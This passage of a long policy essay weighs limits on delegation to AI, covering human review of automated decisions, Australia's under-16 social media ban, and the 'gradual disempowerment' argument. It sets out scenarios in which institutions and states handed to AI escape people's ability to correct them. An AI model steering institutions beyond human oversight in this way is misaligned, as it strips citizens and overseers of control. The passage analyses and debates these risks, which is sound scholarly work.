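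Reviewers must also be able to disagree with the system safely. In early guidance, summarised in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO called for reviewers to have the authority to overrule the system and the confidence that they would not be punished for it. It also wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have assessed the cases. California's AB 2575, which the legislature passed in 2026, would protect health workers' freedom to choose whether to override AI advice. It would also stop developers and healthcare providers from using that choice as a defence when the advice harms a patient.

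None of this proves that a reviewer can catch errors. Airports test their security staff by inserting false images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and an insurer could similarly plant files with known mistakes. If the underwriter catches nine out of ten, her approval is some evidence that a file is sound. She could also decide a random sample of files without seeing the system's answers, which would show how often her decisions differ from the system's and help her keep her skills. Regulators could demand both sets of results, which would be more persuasive evidence than a signature on every file.

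The law can instead let the machine decide and give people a right to human review afterwards, as Britain now does in most cases. Reviewers then handle fewer files, and the person affected can point out what the system missed. But this works only if people know about the decision, have time to challenge it and believe they could succeed. The Dutch parents whom officials falsely accused of benefit fraud had rights of appeal, but many spent years trying to clear their names.

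### The laws and the five conditions

Elected legislatures approved all of these laws, and California and Illinois can repeal theirs by the ordinary process. The GDPR meets the first condition less fully, because the European Parliament cannot formally propose its repeal and one country's voters cannot change it alone. The laws are also general and public, and courts can review how authorities apply them. British ministers' power to define meaningful involvement is a weakness under the second condition, because a government could use it to approve the oversight its own departments already have.

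Article 22 and SB 947 clearly meet the third condition, because they protect people from decisions that others make about them. The Illinois law is a harder case because it protects patients from companies that sell bad therapy but also overrides the choice of adults who understand the risks and would prefer a cheap chatbot to a long wait for a therapist.

Whether requiring a person to decide meets the fourth condition, that no milder means would do, depends on the decision. For a refused credit card, information and a later human review may be enough. A worker who has lost her wages, or a patient who needs treatment now, cannot wait for a review, so the case for requiring a person to decide beforehand is stronger. But if people only sign what the system has decided, as under the imaginary insurance law, the requirement is not even rationally connected to its aim. SB 947 would have the same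 flaw if the authorities accepted reviews that merely repeat the system's data.

All of these laws can meet the fifth condition, because authorities can enforce them using complaints and employers' records. But checking whether review is real requires recording how reviewers work, so employers should collect only what the check requires. The Illinois law restricts what companies may offer and advertise as therapy, but it does not punish someone who tells a general chatbot about her marriage. Extending the law to her would require the state to read the conversation.

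## Minimum ages for social media, 2023–2026

A government can limit what people do on their phones without punishing them or reading their messages, by putting the legal duty on the company that supplies the product. Australia did this on 10 December 2025, when it became the first country to ban under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms. Part of the case for such a law is that a teenager who quits a platform on their own loses touch with the friends who stay, even if they would all prefer to quit together. Economists tested this idea on American students in 2023.

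### What students would pay for everyone to quit

For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) recruited undergraduates from across the United States, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users in the main samples. They first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their own accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. A computer would set the payment at random, and students selected to quit would receive it only if it exceeded the amount they had asked for. Students had no reason to exaggerate, because asking for more could make them miss an offer they would have accepted but could not raise the payment.

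Next, the students said how much they would need to be paid to quit if the researchers had also asked all the other participants at their university to quit for money. Finally, they said how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participants quit, including themselves.

| Average answer from users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| **Quitting alone** | would need $55 | would need $47 |
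| **Quitting after the others have been asked to** | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| **Everyone quitting together** | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

On these figures, the average TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus used it. Quitting alone would leave the student another $55 worse off, or $79 in total, so the student stays. The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which people use without caring much who else does, and found that users wanted to keep the apps.

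About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave the platform. Because the rest would not, this does not quite fit our definition of a collective trap, in which everyone would gain if all quit.

The method has other limits. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. The students also had to imagine a mass deactivation, and those in the Instagram study on average gave it only a 45% chance of happening. A month's break may also be more attractive than a permanent one. Most TikTok users would pay for the break, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok, according to the researchers' later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). All the participants were adults, so the experiment is only indirect evidence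 about children.

### Duties on the platforms

Australia's Parliament passed its minimum-age law in November 2024. The law requires companies to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and parents cannot waive it. It covers ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, but not messaging services such as WhatsApp or games such as Roblox. Companies that do not comply face fines of up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million). In June 2026, the government announced plans to double the maximum fine, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

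Children and parents face no penalty under the Australian law, so a court cannot use it to fine a child's father as the Bolton magistrates did in 1840. Regulators can also supervise ten companies far more easily than every family with a teenager. But the law relies on those companies to find and remove their own users, and they lose business by doing so.

The law lets companies choose how to check ages. The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth, which a child can make up. Software can estimate age from a selfie, or from a user's language, login patterns and contacts. A platform can also ask for an identity document, but the law requires it to offer an alternative to government identification. Companies must destroy the information they collect for an age check once they have used it.

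### The first year

*Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, followed 803 children aged 10 to 15. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% just before the ban to 42.1% about three months after it began. Use fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because children can watch many videos without logging in. Among those who still had accounts, half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% had used a VPN, which can make a phone appear to be in another country.

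*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over it and found no clear difference in use. With 408 participants, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as daily use falling from 90% to 45%. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, so the law may have had a modest effect that the study was too small to confirm.

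In *Why Bans Fail*, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) estimated that 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying with the ban. In March and April, 63.8% of that age group had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of Australians aged 16 to 18. The first figure is about 73% of the second, and they attributed the 27% gap to the ban. Two of the researchers own shares in a company that helps people spend less time on social media, which gives them an interest in alternatives to bans.

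By June the estimate had fallen to 6%, and 92% of the younger group had used a restricted platform in the past week, according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the 6% implies that about 98% of the comparison group used the platforms, while the earlier calculation used 87%. But the rise in the younger group's use from 64% to 92% does not depend on the comparison group.

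Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in December 2026 that it had removed 1,536,000 accounts belonging to under-16s since the ban began (The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026). This is a count of accounts, not children, and a child can hold several accounts or open new ones. *Under pressure from Australia* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the regulator was still investigating whether Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat were obeying the law.

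We know less about whether the ban has made children happier or healthier. About 65% of the children in the official evaluation thought the ban had not affected them, and most reported little or no change in their wellbeing. In the *Why Bans Fail* survey, teenagers who complied felt less pressure to check their phones and spent more quality time with family and friends, but were also more bored and found it harder to keep up with friends.

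### Waiting for friends to leave

Teenagers subject to the ban told Bursztyn and colleagues that they would stop using the platforms only once, on average, 68% of their peers had stopped, but they believed that only about 30% had. In the June survey, half of the teenagers said they had left at least one platform and then returned when they saw that most others were still using it. Leaving could also hurt their social standing, since 45% thought that those who left were less popular and only 4% thought they were more popular.

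In Schelling's dilemma, each person does better by not holding back, however many others do. These teenagers describe something closer to choosing which side of the road to drive on, because they say they would stop if enough others did. If so, a law that got most of them off the platforms might need little enforcement afterwards. The American students' answers are less encouraging, since they still wanted $39 to leave TikTok when the others had been offered money to leave, though some of the others might have refused the offer.

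The ban may work better for children who have not yet joined. In the official evaluation, the proportion who agreed that "most kids my age use social media" fell from 85% to 74%. Parents of 10- to 12-year-olds also felt less pressure to allow what other parents allowed. It is too early to know whether these children will stay away when they are 14.

### Other countries

Other governments have followed Australia despite the disappointing results. Barnes and colleagues report that Britain announced a similar ban for under-16s in June 2026, with additional restrictions. France's National Assembly passed a bill for under-15s with provisions for parental consent. Denmark, Spain, Poland, Slovenia and Malaysia were considering bans. The United States had no national ban, but by late 2025 nine states had passed laws on minors' use of social media, some of which required only a parent's permission.

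Estonia has resisted this approach. In October 2025 it declined to sign a declaration on protecting children online that most EU governments supported, and argued for digital education and better enforcement of existing rules.

### Objections and replies

Age checks affect adults too, because a platform has to assess every user's age to find the children. Face scans and identity documents can leak, and software that guesses age from people's messages and contacts examines much more than a shop assistant who glances at a driving licence. Defenders can point to the duty to destroy the information, but users have to trust the company to do it. Defenders can also point out that platforms already study their users to sell advertising, but that is a poor reason to require more surveillance.

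Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group in Sydney, challenged the law in Australia's High Court in November 2026. The group relied on the freedom of political communication that judges have found implied in the constitution (McGuirk, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). Reddit's lawyer called the ban a "profound restriction on political debate" (AsiaOne, *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court*, 2026). The government's lawyer replied that the burden on teenagers was modest (Nathan Reed, *Stephen Lloyd SC says Social Media ban burdens teens modestly*, 2026). The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

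Without an account, teenagers can still read public posts but can't join the discussion. They may not be able to follow it either, since TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from logged-out users. But they can still organise through messaging services, and the restriction ends at 16, before they can vote.

Some critics expect children to move to other services. In the official evaluation, the proportion who used messaging services every day rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and online gaming also increased slightly. The evaluation found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots. A more effective ban might cause more displacement. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps much more if everyone left TikTok at once than if one person left alone. Whether displacement matters depends on where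 children go, since messaging friends may well be better for them than watching videos chosen by an algorithm. A more worrying result is that a third of parents whose children used social media did not know it, compared with 23% before the ban.

The evidence that social media harms children is also weaker than much of the political debate suggests. Barnes and colleagues describe it as largely correlational, and say the associations are often weak and vary from child to child. Governments reply that they should not wait for proof while children may be getting hurt. That is a reasonable argument for a limited and reversible measure, but it would justify almost any restriction if legislators never had to check the results. Australia's law requires an independent review within two years.

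Supporters also blame the platforms for the poor results. Louise Holly, a researcher at the University of Geneva, argued that the law was meant to change companies' practices rather than children's habits (Sky News' *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference*, 2026). The official evaluation partly supports her, because many children had never faced an age check. But changing companies' practices is useful only if it eventually changes what happens to children, and many teenagers easily passed the checks they did face.

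### Adults in the same trap

A ban for under-16s rests partly on the belief that they are too young to judge the risks, and Mill also made an exception for children. Participants in the American experiment were 21 on average, which suggests that adults can be caught in a similar trap. Yet Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that a ban for adults would make sense. Older people may worry less about missing out and use the platforms more for information, and even many of the students would lose something they valued.

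They prefer milder measures, such as fewer notifications by default, breaks that groups of friends agree to take together, and perhaps a moderate tax. A tax, like the American overtime rule, would let the people who most valued the activity continue. But it would also make the platform less useful to them, because fewer of their friends would be there.

A ban for everyone would require the state to close the platforms or block access to them rather than check ages, and adults use those platforms to campaign against the government. The students' answers therefore give some support to helping adults leave together, but they fall far short of justifying a ban.

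### Judging Australia's law

The law meets the first two conditions fairly well. An elected parliament passed it, about two-thirds of parents in the official evaluation supported it, and its opponents could challenge it in the country's highest court. The law defines restricted platforms in general terms, but the minister can make rules that name particular services, and a government could misuse that power against a platform it disliked.

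Protecting children is enough to satisfy the third condition if the harm is real. Carrying out teenagers' own wishes is a weaker justification, because 72% of those surveyed would rather have an app that limited their daily use than a ban. The fourth condition is harder to meet because time limits or a parental-consent rule would restrict less, although parents might consent under pressure from other families. Australia has not shown that these measures would fail, and a ban that most teenagers evade has little advantage over them.

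The fifth condition, on surveillance and speech, is the most difficult. Under Australia's law, no official inspects a child's phone, and nobody has to report a neighbour's child, as Koreans once reported tutors. In that respect the law is closer to the closing hours for Korean academies than to the tutoring ban. But fining suppliers can move surveillance from the state to companies. The threat of larger fines gives platforms good reason to demand more documents from users, including adults, and to examine more of their behaviour. So far the checks have been fairly light and have not worked well.

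Better technology could ease this conflict. An independent service could confirm that a user is over 16 without telling the platform who she is, and without learning which platform she wants to use. Children could still borrow an older brother's account, and to stop that, a government would need to keep checking who was using the phone. Australia's law can therefore meet the fifth condition only if its government tolerates some evasion.

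Limits on personal delegation to AI would be harder to enforce through suppliers than minimum ages for social media. A social media company needs to know only a user's age, but a company that had to stop its chatbot from choosing people's pensions would have to check what each person asked for, even if software did the checking and reported the results to nobody.

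## The argument that delegation to AI could disempower people, 2019–2026

Most of the laws described so far protected particular people from particular harms, such as a child at a machine after closing time or a job applicant rejected by software. A general limit on delegation to AI is harder to justify, because most single acts of delegation harm nobody. Since 2019 several researchers have argued that the danger comes from the combined effect of many such acts, and would remain even if every AI system did what its user asked.

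### Forerunners

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, published the essay *What failure looks like*. One of the failures it describes does not require AI systems that seek power for themselves. Christiano argued that machine learning is good at pursuing goals people can measure and much worse at pursuing what they really care about. For example, a city can count reported crimes more easily than it can measure how safe its residents are. If it uses powerful AI to lower the count, the count may fall because residents have given up reporting crimes. Christiano thought people would notice such failures and fix many of them at first, but that this would eventually become too complicated for human reasoning.

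In 2023, Andrew Critch retold his 2021 story of automated companies, described in the first section, in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale AI risks that he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *TASRA* sorts the risks by who would be responsible. The automated companies belong to its first category, harm for which nobody in particular is to blame because so many developers and firms contributed to it. Such harm would be awkward for regulators, who usually look for a company that has done something wrong.

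### Why institutions need people

The term "gradual disempowerment" comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper six researchers released in January 2025. In *Position*, a version for a machine-learning conference, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways people influence large institutions. One is deliberate control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other exists because institutions cannot work without people. A company needs staff, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can ignore their interests for long. Nobody designed this second kind of influence, and it works even where there are no elections. A dictator who orders the army to fire on a crowd still depends on soldiers who might refuse.

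80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, lists the paper's main claims. In slightly shorter form, they are:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because they depend on human work and thinking.
2. AI systems may become able to do most of that work better or more cheaply.
3. Institutions that depend less on people will serve them less well.
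4. An institution that stops serving people will push others in the same direction.
5. People could then lose the power to reverse the process, perhaps permanently.

The second claim is about why AI might differ from earlier machines. A weaver who lost his job to a power loom could look for other work that needed a human mind. If AI can do most mental work, many people who lose their jobs will have no comparable work to move to, and employers will have little reason to fear a strike.

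The third claim is easy to miss because delegation at first makes the people who delegate more powerful. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of a financial firm whose AI traders beat human ones and politicians who win elections with AI advisers. Their rivals copy them. Some years later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. Officials discover that they no longer understand the system running a public service well enough to change it. Our imaginary insurer would be in a similar position once it had no underwriters left who could take the work back. By this stage, the systems may be pursuing a measure of success that no longer matches what people need, as Christiano feared.

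The fourth claim matters most for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by law. In the past, people with little power in one part of society could often use another part to get it back. British workers who could not shorten their day by bargaining with mill owners, for example, got help from Parliament. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken several of these sources of power at once. If companies need fewer workers, the government collects less tax from wages and comes to depend on the companies that own the AI. Those companies can then influence the law and the media through which voters learn about it. This makes voters less likely to demand a correction and ministers less able to grant one.

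The severity of disempowerment would depend on how far it went. People might grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrank, or institutions might eventually stop meeting even people's basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI or a temporary handover would not be enough. For example, an insurer that replaced its underwriters with AI but could rehire them next year would not have permanently disempowered anyone.

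### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues describe how a government could escape its citizens' control if nobody restricts delegation to AI, whereas Spencer and Hayek feared that governments would become too powerful by regulating too much.

A government funded by taxes on wages has a selfish reason to keep its people educated, healthy and reasonably content. Governments funded by oil have less reason to do so, and many have been less accountable. A state that drew most of its income from automated companies might resemble them. Ending its dependence on workers' taxes would remove one safeguard, but others would remain. Norway, for example, stayed a democracy after finding oil, helped by the strong institutions it already had.

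But AI could weaken those too. Police officers and civil servants can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly, whereas an automated system generally does what its operators tell it. Officials would also have ordinary reasons to delegate, such as shorter queues and lower costs, and competing governments would be reluctant to run slower ministries or weaker armies than their rivals. Over time, laws and procedures might become too complicated for any person to understand. Elections could continue, but the winners would have little idea how to change what the state does.

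This outcome does not quite fit the first section's definition of authoritarian rule, because there may be no ruler who has escaped the control of courts and voters, and perhaps no person in charge at all. But it would make it easier for someone to become such a ruler, because they would need the cooperation of far fewer people than past dictators did.

The state could respond by restricting delegation by everyone else, but if only the law keeps companies serving people, this works only as long as the government keeps serving people too. Government departments face the same temptation to delegate, and a ministry could even use AI to decide which companies may use AI. So a restriction on business needs to come with limits on the state's own delegation, and voters and judges need to stay able to overrule both. The first two of our five conditions, on elected legislatures and independent courts,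 would therefore help make a restriction effective as well as keep it liberal.

### Limits as stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues discuss limits on AI's influence, including required human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because each one gives up some of what AI could have produced, and this loss grows as the systems improve. People also gain more by breaking the rules, finding a way round them or moving to a country without them.

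In the earlier example, each of the hundred insurers saved 30 by delegating, so if inspectors caught one violation in ten, a fine had to exceed 300 to deter them. If better AI raises the saving to 90, the fine has to exceed 900, or inspectors must catch three violations in ten. If a parliament sets a fixed fine, the law will deter less each year as AI improves.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the paper but was more pessimistic, writing that he knew of no good solution and that all the known options seemed horrible. A stopgap can still be worth having if people use the time. Kulveit and colleagues want to use it to learn how to measure human influence and to find ways for institutions to keep serving people whose labour they no longer need, though they admit that the second problem has no good answer so far.

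### A model of competing firms

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give the most precise account of why firms might automate more than is good for them. An example with invented amounts of money shows how the result described in the first section works.

Suppose ten identical firms each have 1,000 jobs that pay £40,000 a year. AI can do any of the jobs equally well for 30% of the wage, which saves £28,000 a year. Each firm automates its easiest jobs first, and fitting AI into each further job costs £40 more than the one before. Workers spend half their income on what the firms sell. A dismissed worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits and loses the other £28,000. The owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products.

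Each automated job therefore reduces spending at the ten firms by £14,000, half of the £28,000 the worker has lost. All ten sell the same product at the same market price, so when total spending falls, the price falls for all of them and each bears a tenth of the loss. The firm that dismissed the worker loses £1,400 in sales, and its nine rivals lose £12,600 between them.

A manager deciding whether to automate one more job compares the £28,000 saving with her firm's £1,400 share of the loss. She keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI into the next job reaches the difference, £26,600, which happens at the 665th job. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full £14,000 loss and each would stop at the 350th job. Acting separately, they automate 1.9 times as many jobs.

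| | Firms decide together | Each firm decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Jobs automated in each firm** | 350 | 665 |
| **Each firm's profit, compared with no automation** | up £2.45 million | up £0.47 million |
| **Workers' total income, compared with no automation** | about 76% | about 53% |

Let *s* be the saving per job, *ℓ* the total spending lost per job, *N* the number of firms, and *k* the rate at which the cost of fitting in AI rises as a firm automates a larger share of its jobs. A firm acting alone automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*, while all the firms together would choose (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*, because a single firm counts only 1/*N* of the lost spending. If *ℓ* is half of *s*, two firms acting separately would automate 1.5 times the share they would choose together, and a very large number of firms would automate nearly twice that share. These ratios hold only if neither formula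 gives a share above 100%.

The manager's calculation does not depend on what the other firms do. Even if all nine rivals stopped at 350 jobs, she would still gain by going on to 665. As in Schelling's dilemma, neither foresight nor an unenforced promise changes her incentive.

An automation tax is a charge on each automated task, equal to the cost that automating it imposes on others. Here the tax would be £12,600 a year for each job, or 31.5% of the wage, and it would make each firm stop at 350.

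The result holds under several changes to the assumptions. If owners spent half their profits on the firms' products, the ratio would fall only from 1.9 to about 1.8. If wages fell as people lost their jobs, firms would have less reason to automate, but would still automate too much once they began. AI that produces more than the worker it replaces makes the problem worse, because each firm also hopes to take customers from the others, but they all expand and the gains cancel out.

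Other changes to the model's assumptions matter more. If dismissed workers soon found better-paid jobs, automation would increase spending and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely because workers displaced in the past have usually suffered large and lasting losses, but that is a forecast about AI and cannot be derived from the model. The model also has a single industry, a single period and no foreign competitors. It counts money incomes, so it leaves out much of what buyers gain when prices fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs have not yet been large enough for the effect to show up, and describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. To detect the effect, they suggest looking for falling profits in industries that are dismissing many workers, since cheaper production should normally raise profits.

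The model covers lost demand but not lost influence. It doesn't include voting or distinguish between automating the packing of boxes and automating decisions about who gets insurance. Fixing the loss of demand can even worsen the loss of influence. If the government replaced every dismissed worker's wage in full, spending would no longer fall and the trap would disappear, but by the formula each firm would automate 700 jobs instead of 665. People would be financially secure, but many more of them would live on payments from a government that no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues would see this dependence as part of the danger.

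### How far people have delegated

Some companies have replaced staff with AI on a large scale. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite news reports that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI. More than 100,000 American technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and reports cited AI as a main cause in over half the cases. These explanations deserve some caution, because executives have an incentive to attribute layoffs to AI rather than admit to investors that they hired too many people.

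A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*. These employees may be keeping control and losing only routine work, or they may be becoming supervisors who approve everything. Their job titles are not enough to determine which is happening, for the reasons given in the section on automated decisions.

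Usage data suggest that businesses delegate more completely than individuals do. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that businesses using its models through their own software handed over whole tasks in 77% of uses. People using its chatbot directly handed over a task with little further involvement in 39% of conversations, up from 27% about eight months earlier. Researchers who studied ChatGPT that year found that 40% of users' messages asked it to produce something and about half asked for information or advice, which leaves the decision to the user, at least formally.

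Officials also delegate to AI, but it is harder to say how much. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion. A month later Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, while keeping legal responsibility for it himself. Both cases attracted attention because they were unusual. The Dutch benefits scandal, which grew out of routine work in an ordinary government office, is probably a better guide to the risk.

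Evidence that competition drives delegation is mixed. The British company reports described in the first section show growing concern about falling behind, but many executives also trust AI more than their own judgment and would presumably use it without competitive pressure. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention research that suggests some managers automate to avoid labour disputes instead. Companies whose treatment of workers came under public scrutiny invested in AI that automates work, but not in other information technology. Comparing similar firms in crowded and concentrated markets would be more informative, because the model predicts more automation in crowded markets.

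### Whether people have lost influence

The most direct evidence concerns individuals. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) summarises an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. The researchers looked for exchanges that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. They found a severe risk of this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though the risk appeared to be increasing. Because millions of people use Claude, even a rare problem affects many people. But the researchers could see only the conversations, not what users did afterwards, and the increase may partly reflect changes in who uses Claude and for what.

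*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the full study, separates this problem from gradual disempowerment, which is more permanent and built into institutions, but suggests how the two could be connected. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, and their members tend to adopt whatever the AI suggests, more and more important work will reflect values that its human authors would not have chosen by themselves.

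Evidence of a wider loss of human power is missing, partly because researchers have not agreed on what to measure. EconoTimes fairly describes such a loss as a possible future rather than a measured outcome. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes the danger seriously but argues that the concept still needs a formal framework to define it clearly, even for military systems alone. One possible measure is the share of national income that goes to wages, although it changes for many other reasons. Another is how often an organisation manages to reverse a policy that its AI systems recommended.

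The danger may be real even though evidence for it is missing. The same article warns that the decline could be so subtle that people notice it only after they have given up authority. But a theory that predicts little visible change until late is hard to test, and a legislator who wants to restrict people's choices now should not treat the lack of evidence as support for the theory.

### Whether good advice would prevent it

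Critics who expect AI systems to be honest and obedient object that a company's directors can ask an AI what will happen to them before they hand over more control. If the AI truthfully answers that they will be powerless in ten years, the directors will choose something else, because people with power usually want to keep it. On this view, humanity could lose control only if its most powerful members never asked this obvious question or ignored the answer.

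Defenders of the argument reply that a warning does not help people who cannot act on it without falling behind their competitors. For example, two rival companies might have equally good AI. The managers of one tell it to make the company as powerful as possible. The managers of the other give the same instruction, but add that people must stay in charge. If that condition puts the second company at any disadvantage, the first grows faster, and good advice to the second does not change this.

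The critics answer that owners can let AI run a company and still decide who runs it and what happens to the profits, so meeting the condition may require giving up very little. I think much of the disagreement is about how much people would have to give up.

If keeping people in charge slowed a company's growth by one percentage point a year, a rival that started at the same size and didn't keep people in charge would take about 70 years to become twice as large as that company. If the difference were 10 percentage points, it would take about seven years. Companies that keep people in charge might survive the first difference for a long time, but probably not the second.

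Defenders of the argument also doubt that people would listen to warnings from AI. Governments have had detailed warnings about climate change for decades and have done less than their own advisers recommend. And people want conflicting things. A minister may want both to keep control in the long run and to avoid a painful reform this year, and an AI adviser that respects her wishes can help her with either.

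Good advice from AI would keep people from losing power without noticing, but it would not free them from a collective trap that everyone can see. It could, however, make a law against the trap easier to justify. Mill's case for a nine-hour day assumed that the workers understood their position and wanted to change it. If AI advisers gave managers and voters the same understanding, a restriction could carry out their wishes instead of overriding them.

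### Owners and voters

Another objection is that people will still own the machines. Shareholders want dividends and can replace directors who let a company pursue other goals. Politicians can win votes by attacking a government that neglects its people while it builds data centres. Critics therefore think AI is more likely to concentrate power among a few people than to take it from everyone.

Defenders reply that this overstates how much control people have now. Most shareholders know little about what their companies do, and chief executives and prime ministers often end up serving the needs of the organisations they are supposed to lead. That is true, but it shows that human control is weak, not that it will vanish. Shareholders who usually pay little attention can still revolt when their company does badly.

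The critics' alternative should also worry a liberal society. If a few thousand owners controlled most of the economy and the government needed nobody else, the rest of the population would still have lost its influence. The distinction does affect the remedy, because requiring human underwriters doesn't change who owns the insurer. Anyone who fears concentrated power more than runaway institutions should therefore look first at ownership, competition and checks on political leaders.

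### Missing opposition and missing detail

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that these scenarios leave out people's resistance. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and the work of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has argued that smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation and surveillance, could accumulate until society collapses. Both accounts describe feedback that makes matters worse, but none that slows the process. In Jedlička's view, they treat technology as a force that develops by itself while society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition.

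He points out that people respond to what they believe is happening as well as to what is happening. Customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The prediction that AI will make people powerless could instead defeat itself, if enough people believe it and organise to prevent that outcome. The idea has begun to reach a wide public, and CBS News covered it in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

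The history of working hours supports Jedlička up to a point. Mill workers, reformers and some owners organised and eventually won an enforceable law, but it took nearly fifty years. They also relied on things that AI might weaken, including the mills' need for workers. Opposition to delegation would have to succeed while workers and voters still had enough power to force a change. Jedlička also thinks the anticipation of advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict, and that trends may reverse or split between countries.

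Other critics have asked for a concrete story in which every step is plausible and AI systems end up in control, rather than a dictator or a group of rich shareholders. They ask how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power and why no politician would campaign against what was happening. Defenders answer that the damage would come from the combined effect of many reasonable decisions, so no single step would look like the moment of failure. This reply is coherent, but it gives readers little to check.

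The lack of detail may help explain why estimates differ so much. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that he put the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. This is a personal judgment that no existing data could confirm or refute. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. It also notes that some people would not consider every such future a catastrophe, since a society managed well by benevolent AI systems might be happy.

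### Delegation that gives people more power

Delegating a task often increases a person's influence. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer can use AI to challenge an eviction, and a residents' group can use it to read a planning application that runs to thousands of pages. People have long gained power by delegating to others, such as lawyers, trade unions and members of parliament. *Who's in Charge?* therefore does not treat deferring to an AI as harmful in itself.

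Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. One of their research priorities is distinguishing AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and they want AI representatives that act for individuals. But they reply that private gains can add up to a public loss. If the landlord also has an AI lawyer, the tenant may be no better placed than before, and both now depend on systems they don't understand. Frank's contests for position had the same structure.

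But people often use AI without competing with anyone. A patient who gets a correct diagnosis from an AI takes nothing from other patients. A tenant who uses AI in a dispute with a landlord is competing, but started at a disadvantage because the landlord could already afford a lawyer. A general limit on delegation would therefore most harm the people who now have the least help. It would also do little to protect their influence over institutions, which depends mainly on what those institutions delegate. If the argument justifies restrictions at all, it supports them best for courts, government departments and large companies, where replacing people with AI also removes those who could refuse an order or change a decision.

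## Which limits on delegation to AI a liberal state could adopt

A legislature could limit delegation to AI in several ways. Kulveit and colleagues suggest oversight rules, taxes, restrictions on what AI systems may own, and the use of tax revenue to help pay for people to stay involved in important work. A legislature could also reserve certain offices for people, require organisations to keep staff who can take work back from AI, or limit what individuals delegate in their own lives. These measures differ most in whom officials would have to monitor.

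### Offices and decisions reserved for people

Company law already reserves some directorships for humans. The Delaware Code, which governs many of the largest American companies, requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human rather than a company or other legal entity. California and Nevada have the same rule, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*. British law requires only one human director and allows companies to fill the other seats. In 2015 Parliament passed a rule that all directors must be human, with some exceptions, but Gateley's *Directors disqualification and corporate directors* reports that ministers had not brought it into force.

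A registrar can enforce these rules by checking a list of names, but directors can comply with them and still ask an AI system what to do, then vote for it. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its staff and experts. The rules give shareholders and courts a person to hold responsible, but they do not ensure that this person makes the decisions.

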